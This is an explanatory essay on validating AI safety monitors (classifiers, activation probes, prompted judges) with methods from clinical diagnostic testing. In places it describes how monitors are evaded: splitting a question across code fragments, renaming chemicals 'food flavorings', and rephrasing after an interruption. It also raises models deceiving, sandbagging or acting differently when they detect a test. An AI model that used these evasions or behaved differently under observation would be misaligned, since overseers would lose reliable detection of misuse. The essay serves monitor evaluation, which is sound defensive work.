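# Validating AI safety monitors by the methods used for clinical diagnostic tests

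## How medicine validates a test, and what an AI safety monitor is

An AI safety monitor is a classifier that scores an AI model's inputs, outputs, reasoning or internal activity and raises an alert when the score passes a set level. Developers use monitors to catch people who want dangerous help from a model, and sometimes to catch the model itself being dishonest. A diagnostic test similarly turns a blood sample, a scan or a set of observations into a result that somebody acts on. Medical researchers have worked for decades on what evidence a test needs before doctors rely on it, and on how studies of tests mislead. Monitors are much newer, and there is no settled procedure for validating them.

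If a computer screened babies for autism by scoring their behaviour in one filmed session, most positive results in the general US population would be wrong. *ASD-FEAT* (2026), a paper on a dataset of infant videos for early screening, reports that 12 to 13% would be correct, given that about 3.2% of US children have autism.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (August 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, left its blocking filters off for a large body of contractors' conversations. Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 as a monitor, prompting it to check every human turn from the affected period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack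 a system to find its failures. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The baby's parents and Anthropic's reviewers both have a positive result and need to know how to interpret it. That depends on the quality of the test, how common the condition is among those tested, and what exactly counts as the condition. Many of the red-team transcripts presumably did contain harmful biological content, so those alerts were right about the text, but they did not identify anyone who meant harm.

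### Sensitivity, specificity and what an alert is worth

Nearly every accuracy figure for a test comes from a two-by-two table that compares the test's results with the truth. In practice, "the truth" means the result of a reference standard, which is the best available way of deciding whether the target condition (the disease, or the harmful request) is present. The table below uses the error rates of a monitor that Anthropic runs on conversations with Claude. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, report that it flagged 78% of potentially harmful conversations at a false positive rate of 1%, with a stronger AI classifier as the reference standard. The table's totals, 10,000 conversations of which 100 are harmful, are round numbers chosen to simplify the arithmetic.

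| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 78 | 99 | 177 |
| No alert | 22 | 9,801 | 9,823 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the monitor flags, here 78 of 100. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 9,801 of 9,900, or 99%. The false positive rate is the remaining 1%. Sensitivity and specificity are calculated down a column of the table, from conversations whose true status is already known. A reviewer looking at an alert doesn't know the status and needs a figure calculated along the row. This is the *positive predictive value*, the share of alerts that are true, here 78 of 177, or 44%. Of the unflagged conversations, 99.8% are harmless, only slightly more than the 99% of all conversations that are harmless. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because this monitor gets 98.8% of conversations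 right and one that never raised an alert would get 99%.

*Prevalence*, the share of all tested items that are true cases, connects the columns to the rows:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

Clinicians often do the same calculation using odds. The positive likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, which is 0.78/0.01 = 78 in the table. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it, so 1 to 99 becomes 78 to 99. The infant screen's figures imply a ratio of only a little over four. In the full research cohort of *ASD-FEAT*, about 7.5% of the infants had autism, and at that prevalence about one positive result in four would be correct. In the general population, one in eight is correct, with the same algorithm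 and error rates. For a monitor that looks for something far rarer than autism, the drop can be much steeper.

All of these figures are for a single *threshold*, the score above which the monitor raises an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also flags more harmless ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve is a popular summary, with 1 for a perfect test and 0.5 for one that does no better than chance. This area is close to useless for monitors, because nine-tenths of the curve's horizontal axis covers thresholds at which a monitor flags more than one harmless conversation in ten, too many for any developer to run it on live traffic. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, compared several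 monitors for bioweapons requests and measured the area only over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale.

A monitor's false positive rate depends on the set of harmless items used to measure it. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) set their threshold to flag at most 5% of a deliberately difficult collection of harmless computer-security work. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set several of their thresholds to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. These figures don't show that one monitor raises fifty times as many false alarms as the other, because the cyber monitor might raise very few on ordinary conversations.

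### The stages of validation

A good two-by-two table is one step in validating a test. The usual names for the steps come from genetics, and *A proposal of a new evaluation framework towards implementation of genetic tests* (Pitini, D'Andrea and colleagues, 2019) defines them clearly. *Analytic validity* is how accurately the laboratory identifies what it measures, such as a particular DNA variant, and it includes precision and robustness. *Clinical validity* is how well the result detects or predicts the disease. *Clinical utility* is the health benefits and harms of testing people and acting on the results, compared with current practice.

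Tests can do well on one of these and fail on the next. *Evaluating genomic tests from bench to bedside* (Lin, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) describes early stool-DNA tests for bowel cancer. Their sensitivity was around 90% in studies that compared known cancer patients with healthy people, but around 25 to 50% in people who came for screening. The developers had to alter the test substantially. The gap is an example of spectrum bias, in which a study gives a misleading estimate of a test's accuracy because its cases differ from those in actual use.

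Other tests have clinical validity but little clinical utility. Factor V Leiden is an inherited variant that raises the risk of blood clots. A test finds it reliably and the link to clotting is well established, but Lin and colleagues judge that patients who have already had a clot, and their relatives, are unlikely to benefit much from knowing. By contrast, people who carry harmful variants of the breast-cancer genes BRCA1 and BRCA2 can have preventive surgery, which studies show improves survival. The two tests differ mainly in whether something effective can be done after a positive result, rather than in accuracy.

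Lin and colleagues also make comparison with existing tests a separate phase. In their example, researchers found ten genetic markers with very strong statistical links to breast cancer in older women, but a risk score that used them did only slightly better than one built on four traditional risk factors. Similarly, a monitor would add little if it caught a large share of harmful requests but the model was going to refuse nearly all of those anyway.

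Surveillance tracks what happens once a test is in routine use, including its use on people it wasn't designed for. Skipping the earlier stages causes problems. *Evaluating diagnostic strategies for early detection of cancer* (Walter, Thompson and colleagues, 2019) cites the prostate-specific antigen (PSA) blood test, which health services gave to whole populations before the results of the screening trials were available.

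Several frameworks divide test validation differently. *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (Fryback and Thornbury, 1991), the oldest of the well-known ones, proposes six levels for medical imaging. The levels are the technical quality of the image, its diagnostic accuracy, its effect on the doctor's thinking, its effect on the treatment plan, its effect on the patient's outcome, and whether its benefits to society exceed its costs. Success at each level is necessary but not sufficient for success at the next. The two middle levels, the effects on the doctor's thinking and on the treatment plan, are the most worth borrowing for monitors. An accurate result leads to a better outcome only if a person believes it and acts differently because of it, and a reviewer who has learned to click through false alarms may do neither.

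The ACCE framework is named for analytic validity, clinical validity, clinical utility and the ethical, legal and social implications of testing. The Foundation for Blood Research developed it with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), as Palomaki, McClain and Haddow recount in *Introduction to ACCE*. It consists of 44 questions, and the evidence to answer them is often missing. *A Systematic Review of the Value Assessment Frameworks* (Hoxhaj, Govaerts and colleagues, 2020) describes how EGAPP, a CDC working group, responded. Where no study shows directly that a test improves health, reviewers build a chain of evidence from analytic validity to clinical validity to utility, and may model the final link. The conclusion is only as strong as the weakest evidence in the chain. This option matters for monitors of rare and catastrophic misuse, because a direct trial would need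 an enormous amount of traffic to capture even a few events.

Walter and colleagues reviewed 16 frameworks and found none that covered a test's whole path from development to patient outcomes while allowing for rare diseases, tests that only select people for further testing, and combinations of tests. Their CanTest framework has five phases. Over these phases, the people tested change from a highly selected group to the intended population, the comparison changes from a near-perfect reference standard to usual care, and the outcomes change from accuracy to health and cost. The phases form a cycle, so a test that fails goes back to an earlier phase for redesign.

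A cyclical process suits monitors better than a fixed sequence of stages. Walter and colleagues cite a review in which new primary care tests took a median of nine years to go from invention to implementation. A monitor that reads one model's internal activity doesn't have that long, because the developer will replace the model long before then and the monitor will need to be retrained and retested. There are also separate checklists for individual studies, including STARD-AI for reporting a study of a diagnostic AI system and QUADAS-3 for judging a study's risk of bias.

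### What monitors read and what they look for

Monitors in current use are of three kinds, and the difference lies mainly in what they take as input.

A *trained text classifier* is a language model, usually a small one, trained to label text as harmful or harmless. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example. The developer writes a "constitution" of permitted and restricted content, has a language model generate many examples of each, and trains the classifier on them. How well a classifier works depends partly on what it reads. An earlier version used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found two ways around it. Attackers scattered fragments of a question through a computer program and had the model reassemble them, or they had the model call chemicals "food flavorings" so that the answer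 looked harmless by itself. The replacement reads the answer together with the prompt, and it was harder to fool but cost about 50% more to run.

An *activation probe* reads no text. As a language model processes each token (a word or piece of a word), every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, its activations. The simplest probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds them up and squashes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

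$$p_t = \sigma(w^{\top} h_t + b)$$

Here $h_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $w$ and $b$ are what the probe learned in training, and $\sigma$ is the squashing function. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give an illustrative figure of 0.1% of the guarded model's own computation, compared with 25% for a large separate classifier. A single token can produce a spuriously high score, so developers often average scores over a run of tokens. Alfano and colleagues, at the company Reflection AI, instead gave their probe a memory that it updates at each token, so that the score reflects the conversation so far. The probe has about 350,000 adjustable parameters and sits on a model called Beam, which has about 501 billion, judging by its name.

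A *prompted language model* is a general-purpose model instructed to look for something, like the Claude Sonnet 5 that went through the contractors' transcripts. It is quick to set up and easy to redirect, but having a second large model read everything is slow and expensive. Zhang and colleagues avoid this expense by having Claude assess its own conversation. After each response, the system appends a short instruction, and Claude states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a human should look at it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. Claude has just processed the conversation, so the assessment adds only a few tokens.

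Developers combine these monitors. In one version of the system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe, a classifier that needs little compute screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a better classifier, and only the second could trigger a refusal. In the final version, a probe screens the traffic first, and a probe and a text classifier together make the decision. Doctors similarly use a cheap triage test to select patients for a definitive one.

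Monitors differ more in what they are meant to detect than in how they work. A *jailbreak* is an input designed to make a model give help it was trained to refuse. *Misuse* is broader, because many harmful requests involve no trick, and it can be very hard to distinguish from legitimate work. In the policy Alfano and colleagues used to construct their test cases, developing a security patch is always harmless and stealing credentials is always harmful. Scanning a network or testing its defences is harmful only if the purpose is malicious, and the purpose may not appear in the text.

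A *deception* monitor detects deception by the model itself. Smith and Chughtai (2025) say deception detectors could be useful in safety evaluations, deployment and training, but point out that checking one requires unambiguous examples of a model being honest and of a model being strategically deceptive. Such examples are much harder to get than harmful requests. A detector can also easily end up detecting something other than deception. The forum post *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector* examined whether probes trained to detect lies also fire on fiction. Adding fiction to the training data as an example of honesty stopped one type of probe from firing on it, but the improvement did not carry over to another kind of harmless text.

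The response to an alert varies just as much. Anthropic's jailbreak monitor refuses the exchange. The cyber probe of Alfano and colleagues is meant to steer the model towards a safe response mid-conversation, after which the score should fall and the conversation can continue. Self-assessment produces a priority score for human review. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, the alert comes during training. Either a trusted labeller examines the flagged answer, or the training process rejects it with a negative reward. A false alarm during training doesn't inconvenience users, but it penalises the model for an honest answer.

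### The intended-use statement

Medical evaluators define a test's purpose before they measure anything. Pitini and colleagues call the description of a test's purpose, target population and actual use the foundation for the rest of the evaluation. Lin and colleagues ask evaluators to specify the disease, the type of patient, the role of the test, the outcomes they want and the current alternatives. *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* (2023) applies this to the training data, which should come from people who represent the intended-use population, including the full range of disease severity.

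The reason is that a test's accuracy depends on who takes it and how the result is used. The people tested determine the prevalence and the mix of easy and hard cases. What happens after a positive result determines how many false alarms are tolerable, and so where the threshold should sit. The first-stage classifier that passed on 10% of traffic was a sensible screening device, but it would have made the product unusable if it had triggered refusals. A framework from the PHG Foundation in Britain, which Hoxhaj and colleagues describe, separates the *assay*, the method of measuring something, from the *test*, which is the assay used on particular people for a particular purpose. Analytic validity is a property of the assay, while clinical validity and utility are properties of the test. In these terms, one probe with two thresholds and two consequences is one assay and two tests, and evidence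 for one test does not automatically support the other.

For a misuse monitor roughly like the cyber probe, a statement might run as follows. (The wording is an illustration and no developer's own.)

The monitor covers conversations in which outside customers use the developer's model as a coding agent, but not those of the developer's own staff or hired red-teamers. It scores every token as the model works, looking for requests for help breaking into computer systems without the owner's permission, and for the model giving such help. When the score passes the threshold, the system interrupts the model and steers it to a safe reply, and a trained reviewer reads the conversation within one working day. Nobody closes an account because of an alert alone. The monitor's benefit is the harm it prevents beyond what the model's own refusals prevent. Users do not know the threshold, but they can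 infer from an interruption that they have crossed it, and try again.

Most of these clauses rule out evidence that might otherwise look convincing. "Outside customers" rules out a figure based only on red-team transcripts. A similar clause would have excluded at least 1,135 of the 1,197 alerts in the contractor review before anyone counted them. "While the model works" rules out a study that scores only finished conversations, since an alert at the end comes too late to interrupt anything. The text may not show whether the model acted "without the owner's permission", in which case no reference standard based on the text alone can settle it.

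The last sentence has no real equivalent in a medical statement. A user whom the system has interrupted can rephrase the request and try again, as often as patience and the developer's account rules allow, whereas a tumour does not change itself to evade the next scan. Sensitivity measured on a fixed set of old attacks may therefore be a poor guide to whether the monitor will catch the next one. This is the largest gap in the medical scheme, and it has its own row in the table below.

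| Stage in medicine | Fryback–Thornbury levels | CanTest phases | Study of a monitor that would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic validity: does the assay measure reliably? | 1 | Some evidence needed beforehand; more in 1 and 2 | Score the same conversations repeatedly, with harmless rewordings and on updated software, and compare the scores |
| Clinical validity: does the result separate cases from non-cases in the setting of use? | 2 | 1 to 3 | Compare alerts with a reference standard, on clear-cut cases to begin with and then on a representative sample of real traffic |
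| Clinical utility: do people do better for being tested? | 3 to 6 | 3 and 4 | Compare reviewers' decisions, completed harms, wrongful refusals and costs with the monitor and without it |
| Surveillance after release | Partly 6 | 5 | Track alerts, confirmed cases, known misses and unplanned uses on live traffic |
| None | None | None | Pay skilled attackers to beat the monitor, and record how long they need and how much harmful help they get |

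Shadow deployment, in which a monitor runs on live traffic and records alerts that nobody acts on, does not fit neatly in this table. It uses the right population, which most accuracy studies do not, but it has no reference standard and so yields only a count of alerts. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used this method and found that their final system flagged 0.05% of traffic. False alarms therefore affected at most 0.05% of that traffic, which is useful to know, but the figure does not measure how many harmful conversations the system missed.

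### Earlier uses of the comparison

Nobody appears to have published an application of the whole staged scheme to AI safety monitors. Parts of it have crossed over, mostly into work on "LLM judges", language models that grade the answers of other models. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) proposes safety checks for judges in medical settings that become stricter as the clinical risk rises. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats a judge as a diagnostic test with a sensitivity and a specificity, and borrows a correction that the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test:

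$$\text{true prevalence} = \frac{\text{share flagged} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

In the table of 10,000 conversations, the monitor flagged 1.77%. The formula gives (0.0177 − 0.01)/0.77, which is 1%, the right answer.

The correction can be large. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports on a judge that checked transaction agents in live use and caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. If such a judge reports defects in 10% of cases, the true rate is between 29 and 56%, though the paper gives this range only as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Where the judge reported no defects, there was nothing to correct.

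Epidemiologists also learned to distrust the formula, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) applies their warnings to LLM judges. The formula divides any error in the assumed sensitivity or specificity by its denominator, which is small for a weak judge, so the error is greatly magnified. When harm is rare, even a good monitor can give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose the specificity in the table were really 98.5% instead of 99%. The same 1.77% of flagged conversations would then imply a prevalence of 0.35%, about a third of the earlier answer. At a specificity of 98%, the formula returns a negative number. A monitor whose specificity shifts by half a percentage point between software versions therefore cannot reliably estimate misuse this rare.

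## Bench studies of whether a monitor measures reliably

Before a laboratory tries a new blood test on patients, it checks the test's analytic validity. *Validation of biomarkers to predict response to immunotherapy in cancer* (Masucci, Cesano and colleagues, 2016) specifies that the specimens should represent the intended patients. The laboratory tests one specimen many times to see whether the result repeats. It dilutes a positive specimen to find the limit of detection, the smallest amount that the test reliably distinguishes from none. It adds other substances, such as the contents of burst red blood cells, to see whether they interfere with the reading. It also sends portions of one specimen to other laboratories to see whether their results agree.

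It is hard to get tests to agree even when everybody follows the instructions. Several assays measure PD-L1, a protein doctors use to help decide who should receive certain cancer drugs. Masucci and colleagues warn that two of these assays may give different results on the same sample, partly because they use different antibodies, scoring methods and cut-offs.

A monitor's developer can run equivalents of the bench studies used for diagnostic tests with few resources. The developer can submit the same conversation again, reword it, surround a harmful passage with harmless text, and run the monitor on different hardware or a new version of the model.

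### Repeating and rewording the same input

An activation probe does a short calculation, so it should return the same score every time on fixed hardware and software. A language model used as a monitor may not, even at temperature zero, where it should always choose the most probable next token. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro at this setting by having it choose the better of two answers to each of 50 prompts, ten times per prompt. The verdict never changed on 40 prompts, but on the other ten, two runs disagreed about a third of the time. The overall winner was the same in every run.

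*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports a much higher rate. When the experimenters reran a judge without changing anything, 21.2% of the outcomes on individual prompts changed, though the total score moved by only about a point. They had picked two almost evenly matched models, which give a judge the least basis for choosing between answers. Both experiments had judges compare answers, so the rate for a monitor that labels text as harmful or harmless has to be measured separately. It may well be lower, since most traffic is plainly harmless.

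*MTMCS-Bench* (2026) ran a safety judge three times on identical outputs and found that the scores hardly changed. Those scores were for whole models, and the totals were stable in the other two experiments as well, so the result doesn't show that individual verdicts are stable. Noise in individual verdicts matters a lot to a user whose conversation the monitor interrupts, even if it matters little to a developer who wants to know how often a model misbehaves.

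Taking a majority vote over repeated runs makes a verdict more reliable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the vote needed 11 runs on average to match the verdict of 50 runs with 95% probability. Running a large model 11 times on every conversation is impractical, but a developer might do it for borderline ones. Voting does not correct a consistent bias, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first.

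Rewording the text is a harder test of reliability. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, paraphrased chatbot responses and scored them with six open-source guard models, which are text classifiers for unsafe content. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, which counts as unsafe. At least one paraphrase changed the label for less than 1% of the responses that a guard had confidently called safe, and for 36 to 75% of those it had confidently called unsafe, depending on the guard.

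There are reasons to discount the second range, alarming as it is. Each additional paraphrase of a response gives the verdict another chance to flip. The same small language model wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the meaning, and it may have softened some toxic text. Several of the percentages are round numbers like 50, 60 and 75, so they were probably calculated from only a few confidently unsafe responses.

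Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to score paraphrases alike, which cut the flips substantially. The training did not always help with odd styles such as legalese and pirate talk. For the larger Granite Guardian model, the share of responses it confidently rated safe that flipped in those styles rose from 19% to 27%.

A study of rewording also needs a baseline, because some verdicts change even when the same request is repeated. *JudgeSense* (2026) compares each judge's agreement across rewordings with its agreement on plain repeats. Across 25 judges, rewording the request lowered agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the task that used an ordered scale and by at most 0.057 on the others. Translation should not change a verdict either, and *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) applies the same kind of check to six judges in six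 languages.

### Limit of detection

Laboratories commonly set an assay's limit of detection at the concentration it detects 95% of the time. A developer could likewise report the shortest harmful passage, in a conversation of a given length, that a monitor flags 95% of the time at its working threshold.

*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) reports tests of widely used language models on long prompts that mixed toxic or hateful sentences with harmless ones. Sensitivity fell as the researchers added harmless sentences. The models balanced missed cases and false alarms best when about a quarter of the prompt was harmful. In a long session with a coding agent, the harmful part might be one request among hundreds of ordinary steps.

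A probe can dilute the signal from a short harmful passage if it scores every token and averages the scores over the whole conversation. If 50 harmful tokens score 0.9 and 9,950 harmless ones score 0.02, the average is 0.024, barely above the 0.02 that an entirely harmless conversation would score. Averaging over a short moving window avoids this, but a long conversation then has many windows, and each is another chance of a false alarm. Google's researchers had broadly similar trouble with long inputs to their Gemini probes.

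### When the transcript lacks the evidence

Some specimens lack the information needed to answer the clinical question, however sensitive the assay. A doctor often can't tell from one raised antibody level whether an infection is recent or years old, so the usual solution is to take a second sample a few weeks later and look for a rise.

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) describes the same situation for monitors. Suppose an AI service holds records for many customers, and the assistant states an address when one of them asks for the delivery address on file. If the address belongs to another customer, that is a serious leak, but the transcript can look the same either way. To find out, someone has to rerun the request with the other customer's data changed. If the stated address changes too, the first answer depended on data it should not have used. Computer scientists call the requirement that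 answers not depend on other customers' data a 2-safety hyperproperty, meaning that it takes two runs to reveal a violation.

Xu uses a standard result to put a ceiling on any monitor that has only one transcript:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1)$$

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing scores 50%. $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the probability distributions of transcripts from clean runs and leaking runs, respectively. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. If $A$ is the set of transcripts that the monitor approves, its balanced accuracy is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}[P_0(A) - P_1(A)]$. TV is by definition the largest possible value of $P_0(A) - P_1(A)$, so balanced accuracy can be at most $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{TV}$.

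Xu wrote 40 kinds of personal record, each with four interchangeable values, and flipped a coin to decide which of two values belonged to the user. The coin flip makes TV exactly zero. The table gives the average balanced accuracy of the language models Xu tested as monitors, with and without an explicit rule for comparing the two values.

| What the monitor had | No comparison rule | Comparison rule |
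|---|---|---|
| One transcript (with the rule, it had to imagine the second run) | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| A second run that Xu actually executed | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The user's true stored value | 68.2% | 100% |

The value the models imagined for the second run matched the real one 1.2% of the time, far below the 25% expected from picking one of the four values at random, because the models mostly repeated the value already in front of them. When Xu gave the models the option of answering that they could not verify the case, they chose it only 12.6% of the time, although it was always the right answer.

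A different failure appeared when Xu made the leak obvious, for example by having the assistant give a blood group as the delivery address. TV was then 1, and a 20-line program caught every leak, but the language models averaged only 60.9%. Adding one sentence that asked whether the value was the right kind for the field raised seven of them from 58.9% to 83.8%. The specimen contained the evidence, but the assay missed it because its procedure was inadequate.

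Language models vary their wording from run to run, so a monitor that compares two runs must distinguish the differences that matter from those that don't. Monitors that compared only the requested value caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the response. Monitors that reacted to any difference caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean traffic. The method did less well on sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with the user, where the average was 83.9% and one model stayed at chance. Xu suggests that deliberate underperformance and behaving differently under observation have the same two-run structure, but the experiments cover neither. A model that recognised the rerun as a test could also behave well during it.

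### Changing the model under the monitor

When a developer updates a model, a text classifier that monitors it can stay the same, but an activation probe may stop working because the update changes the activations that the probe's weights apply to.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small models, froze the probes, and tested them after 12 kinds of model update, for 2,520 combinations in all. After quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) fell by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of combinations. After fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, it fell that far in 43 to 54%. Probes for personal information fared worst and probes for refusal fared best. Retraining a probe recovered nearly all of the loss, which suggests that the updated models usually still contained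 the information the probe needed. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also reports that AUC fell after fine-tuning, by roughly 8 to 10 points on a 3-billion-parameter model. On a 7-billion-parameter model, probes that combined several layers lost about a point at most.

These results all concern ranking, but a developer runs a monitor at one threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, froze the threshold along with the probe. They set it to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later public version. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% while the AUC fell by only 0.0058. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if an update adds the same amount to every score, but that increase can push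 many harmless prompts over the fixed threshold. None of their 18 main tests met Duan's criteria for a stale probe. Duan's reassuring result for quantization therefore does not show whether the thresholds held.

The worst case is somewhat artificial, because it moved a probe from a base model, which only continues text, to the version trained to follow instructions. Few developers would do that without retraining the probe. The false positive rate stayed within a factor of two in six of the eight updates between versions that already followed instructions. In one of the other two, between releases of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the probe missed many more cases, which is the more dangerous kind of error. Its sensitivity fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while the AUC barely changed.

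A simple repair is to reset the threshold after the model is updated. Shire and Kim scored a stored set of harmless prompts on the updated model and reset the threshold so that it again flagged 1% of them. In all nine tests of the first group, this brought the false positive rate back to within about 2% of its target. Laboratories similarly run control specimens with known values when they open a new batch of reagent. Harmless prompts only check for false alarms, however, so a developer also needs some harmful ones to check sensitivity. Duan's preferred repair, a mathematical map from the new activations back to the old ones, restored the ranking in every stale case. When Shire and Kim tried two versions of such a map, the ranking remained good but the false positive rate often stayed well off target.

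Changing only the hardware did almost no harm. Shire and Kim ran one model on two generations of Nvidia chip and got exactly the same activations at only 1 of 17 layers, but the false positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value. Similarly, *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested a compressed, 8-bit copy of TS-Guard, a text monitor for the actions of AI agents, and the copy made the same decision as the original on 63 of 64 inputs.

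### Fresh and reconstructed activations

Laboratories also check whether a stored specimen gives the same reading as a fresh one. For a probe, the fresh specimen corresponds to the activations the model computed while producing its answer. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse a monitor performs without those activations.

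Researchers gave four models, with 12 to 32 billion parameters, anecdotes from an online forum and asked whether the poster was in the wrong. Each question included a hint from the user about the answer. Four monitors, each a small set of extra weights switched on after the exchange, had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. One monitor worked from the model's computation in the original run. The other three worked from the same model's computation on altered versions of the conversation: a paraphrase, the exact text packed into a single message, and the exact conversation with an added system prompt (a standing instruction at the start). All four had to predict the model's behaviour in the original run.

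The AUC was 0.96 to 0.98 with the original activations, 0.95 to 0.97 with the two versions that had the exact text, and 0.87 to 0.91 with the paraphrase. The largest average gain over the best altered version was 0.014. For one of the four models, the confidence intervals for the gain over both exact-text versions included zero. In a second task, on instructions hidden in code submissions, the gain over the best altered version was about 0.01 for both models tested.

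A much simpler measurement, the gap between the model's probabilities for its two possible answers, did nearly as well on the forum task, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.96. It was much less reliable when paraphrasing the question changed whether the answer depended on the hint, and the monitor with original activations had a larger lead in those cases.

The experiment is evidence that a developer can test a new probe on old transcripts by replaying them, as long as the text and formatting are reproduced exactly. The "original" activations were themselves a replay, and a monitor trained on live activations performed almost identically. The models gave one-token answers with no written reasoning, so the finding may not hold for deception that unfolds over a long task. The altered versions went through the same model, so all of these monitors used its activations, and the experiment doesn't show that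 activations add almost nothing to text.

### Interference

The best-known warning about interference in medical testing comes from a blood test for ovarian cancer. *Use of proteomic patterns in serum to identify ovarian cancer* (Petricoin, Ardekani and colleagues, 2002) measured the proteins in blood samples by mass spectrometry and used an algorithm to find a pattern that separated women with cancer from women without it. In 116 further samples, the pattern flagged all 50 from women with cancer and 3 of the 66 from women without it.

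Baggerly, Morris and Coombes (2004), in *Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum*, reanalysed three of the group's datasets. Patterns that separated cancers from controls in one dataset failed to do so in the others. In one dataset, parts of the spectrum that held only noise also separated cancers from controls, which suggests that the laboratory had processed the two groups differently. Baggerly and colleagues concluded that much of the apparent signal could have come from sample processing rather than cancer. Testing on held-back samples does not reveal this problem if those samples have the same processing difference.

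Datasets for testing monitors can have the same fault. Demirkiran and Ernstberger examined 576 records of AI agents working on Linux systems, of which 176 were attacks. Ranking the records only by average command length, with shorter commands treated as more suspicious, gave an AUC of 0.910. In a second dataset, they looked up each tool's name and predicted the label it usually had. This gave an F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, of 0.901. A monitor could therefore score well on this dataset just by memorising tool names. When they held out a whole domain, such as banking or travel, the lookup's score fell to 0.495, because few of the tools appeared in more than one domain.

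A cue that predicts the labels is only a potential interferent, since it may not affect the monitor's score. On the Linux records, an existing monitor's score still separated attacks from honest work among commands of similar length (AUC 0.896), so the score reflected more than length. A laboratory tests for interference directly by adding the suspect substance to a specimen and checking whether the reading changes. Demirkiran and Ernstberger ran a similar test on the tag that marks outside content in the second dataset. Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted to act as a monitor, had blocked 74% of the safe steps with the tag and 0.4% of those without it. They reworded the tag in 64 steps and ran every version three times.

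Rewording the tag that marked content as untrusted lowered Haiku's blocking rate by 8.3 percentage points, and replacing tool names with meaningless codes raised it by 11.5. A placebo edit that changed only the spacing made a difference of 1.6 points. Haiku blocked every unsafe step throughout, so only its false alarms changed. GPT-5.6 Luna hardly changed when given the same inputs. The reworded tag still marked the content as untrusted, so the experiment did not test removing the tag, which could have a larger effect.

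Xu found interference in an early version of the leak experiment. Two leading language models had certified all 40 record types as free of giveaways, but Xu found that the other customer's value was larger or later in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. Monitors that had the user's true value seemed to reach 90% with this giveaway, but reached the 68.2% shown in the table without it.

### Consistency without accuracy

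A monitor can be consistent without being accurate. One that never raises an alert will give the same verdict after any rewording or update. In a less extreme example, Pinneri and Louizos used training to cut the average flip rate of the smaller ShieldGemma guard from 35% to 6.5%, but its accuracy on a benchmark with human labels rose only from 48% to 49%.

Bench studies also use inputs that a researcher chose or wrote, so they don't show how often harmful requests occur in real traffic or how hard the harmless ones are to classify. They are mainly useful for ruling out monitors early. If an update can halve a probe's sensitivity, an earlier accuracy figure is of little use until somebody repeats the measurement.

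## Accuracy studies on clear-cut and on difficult cases

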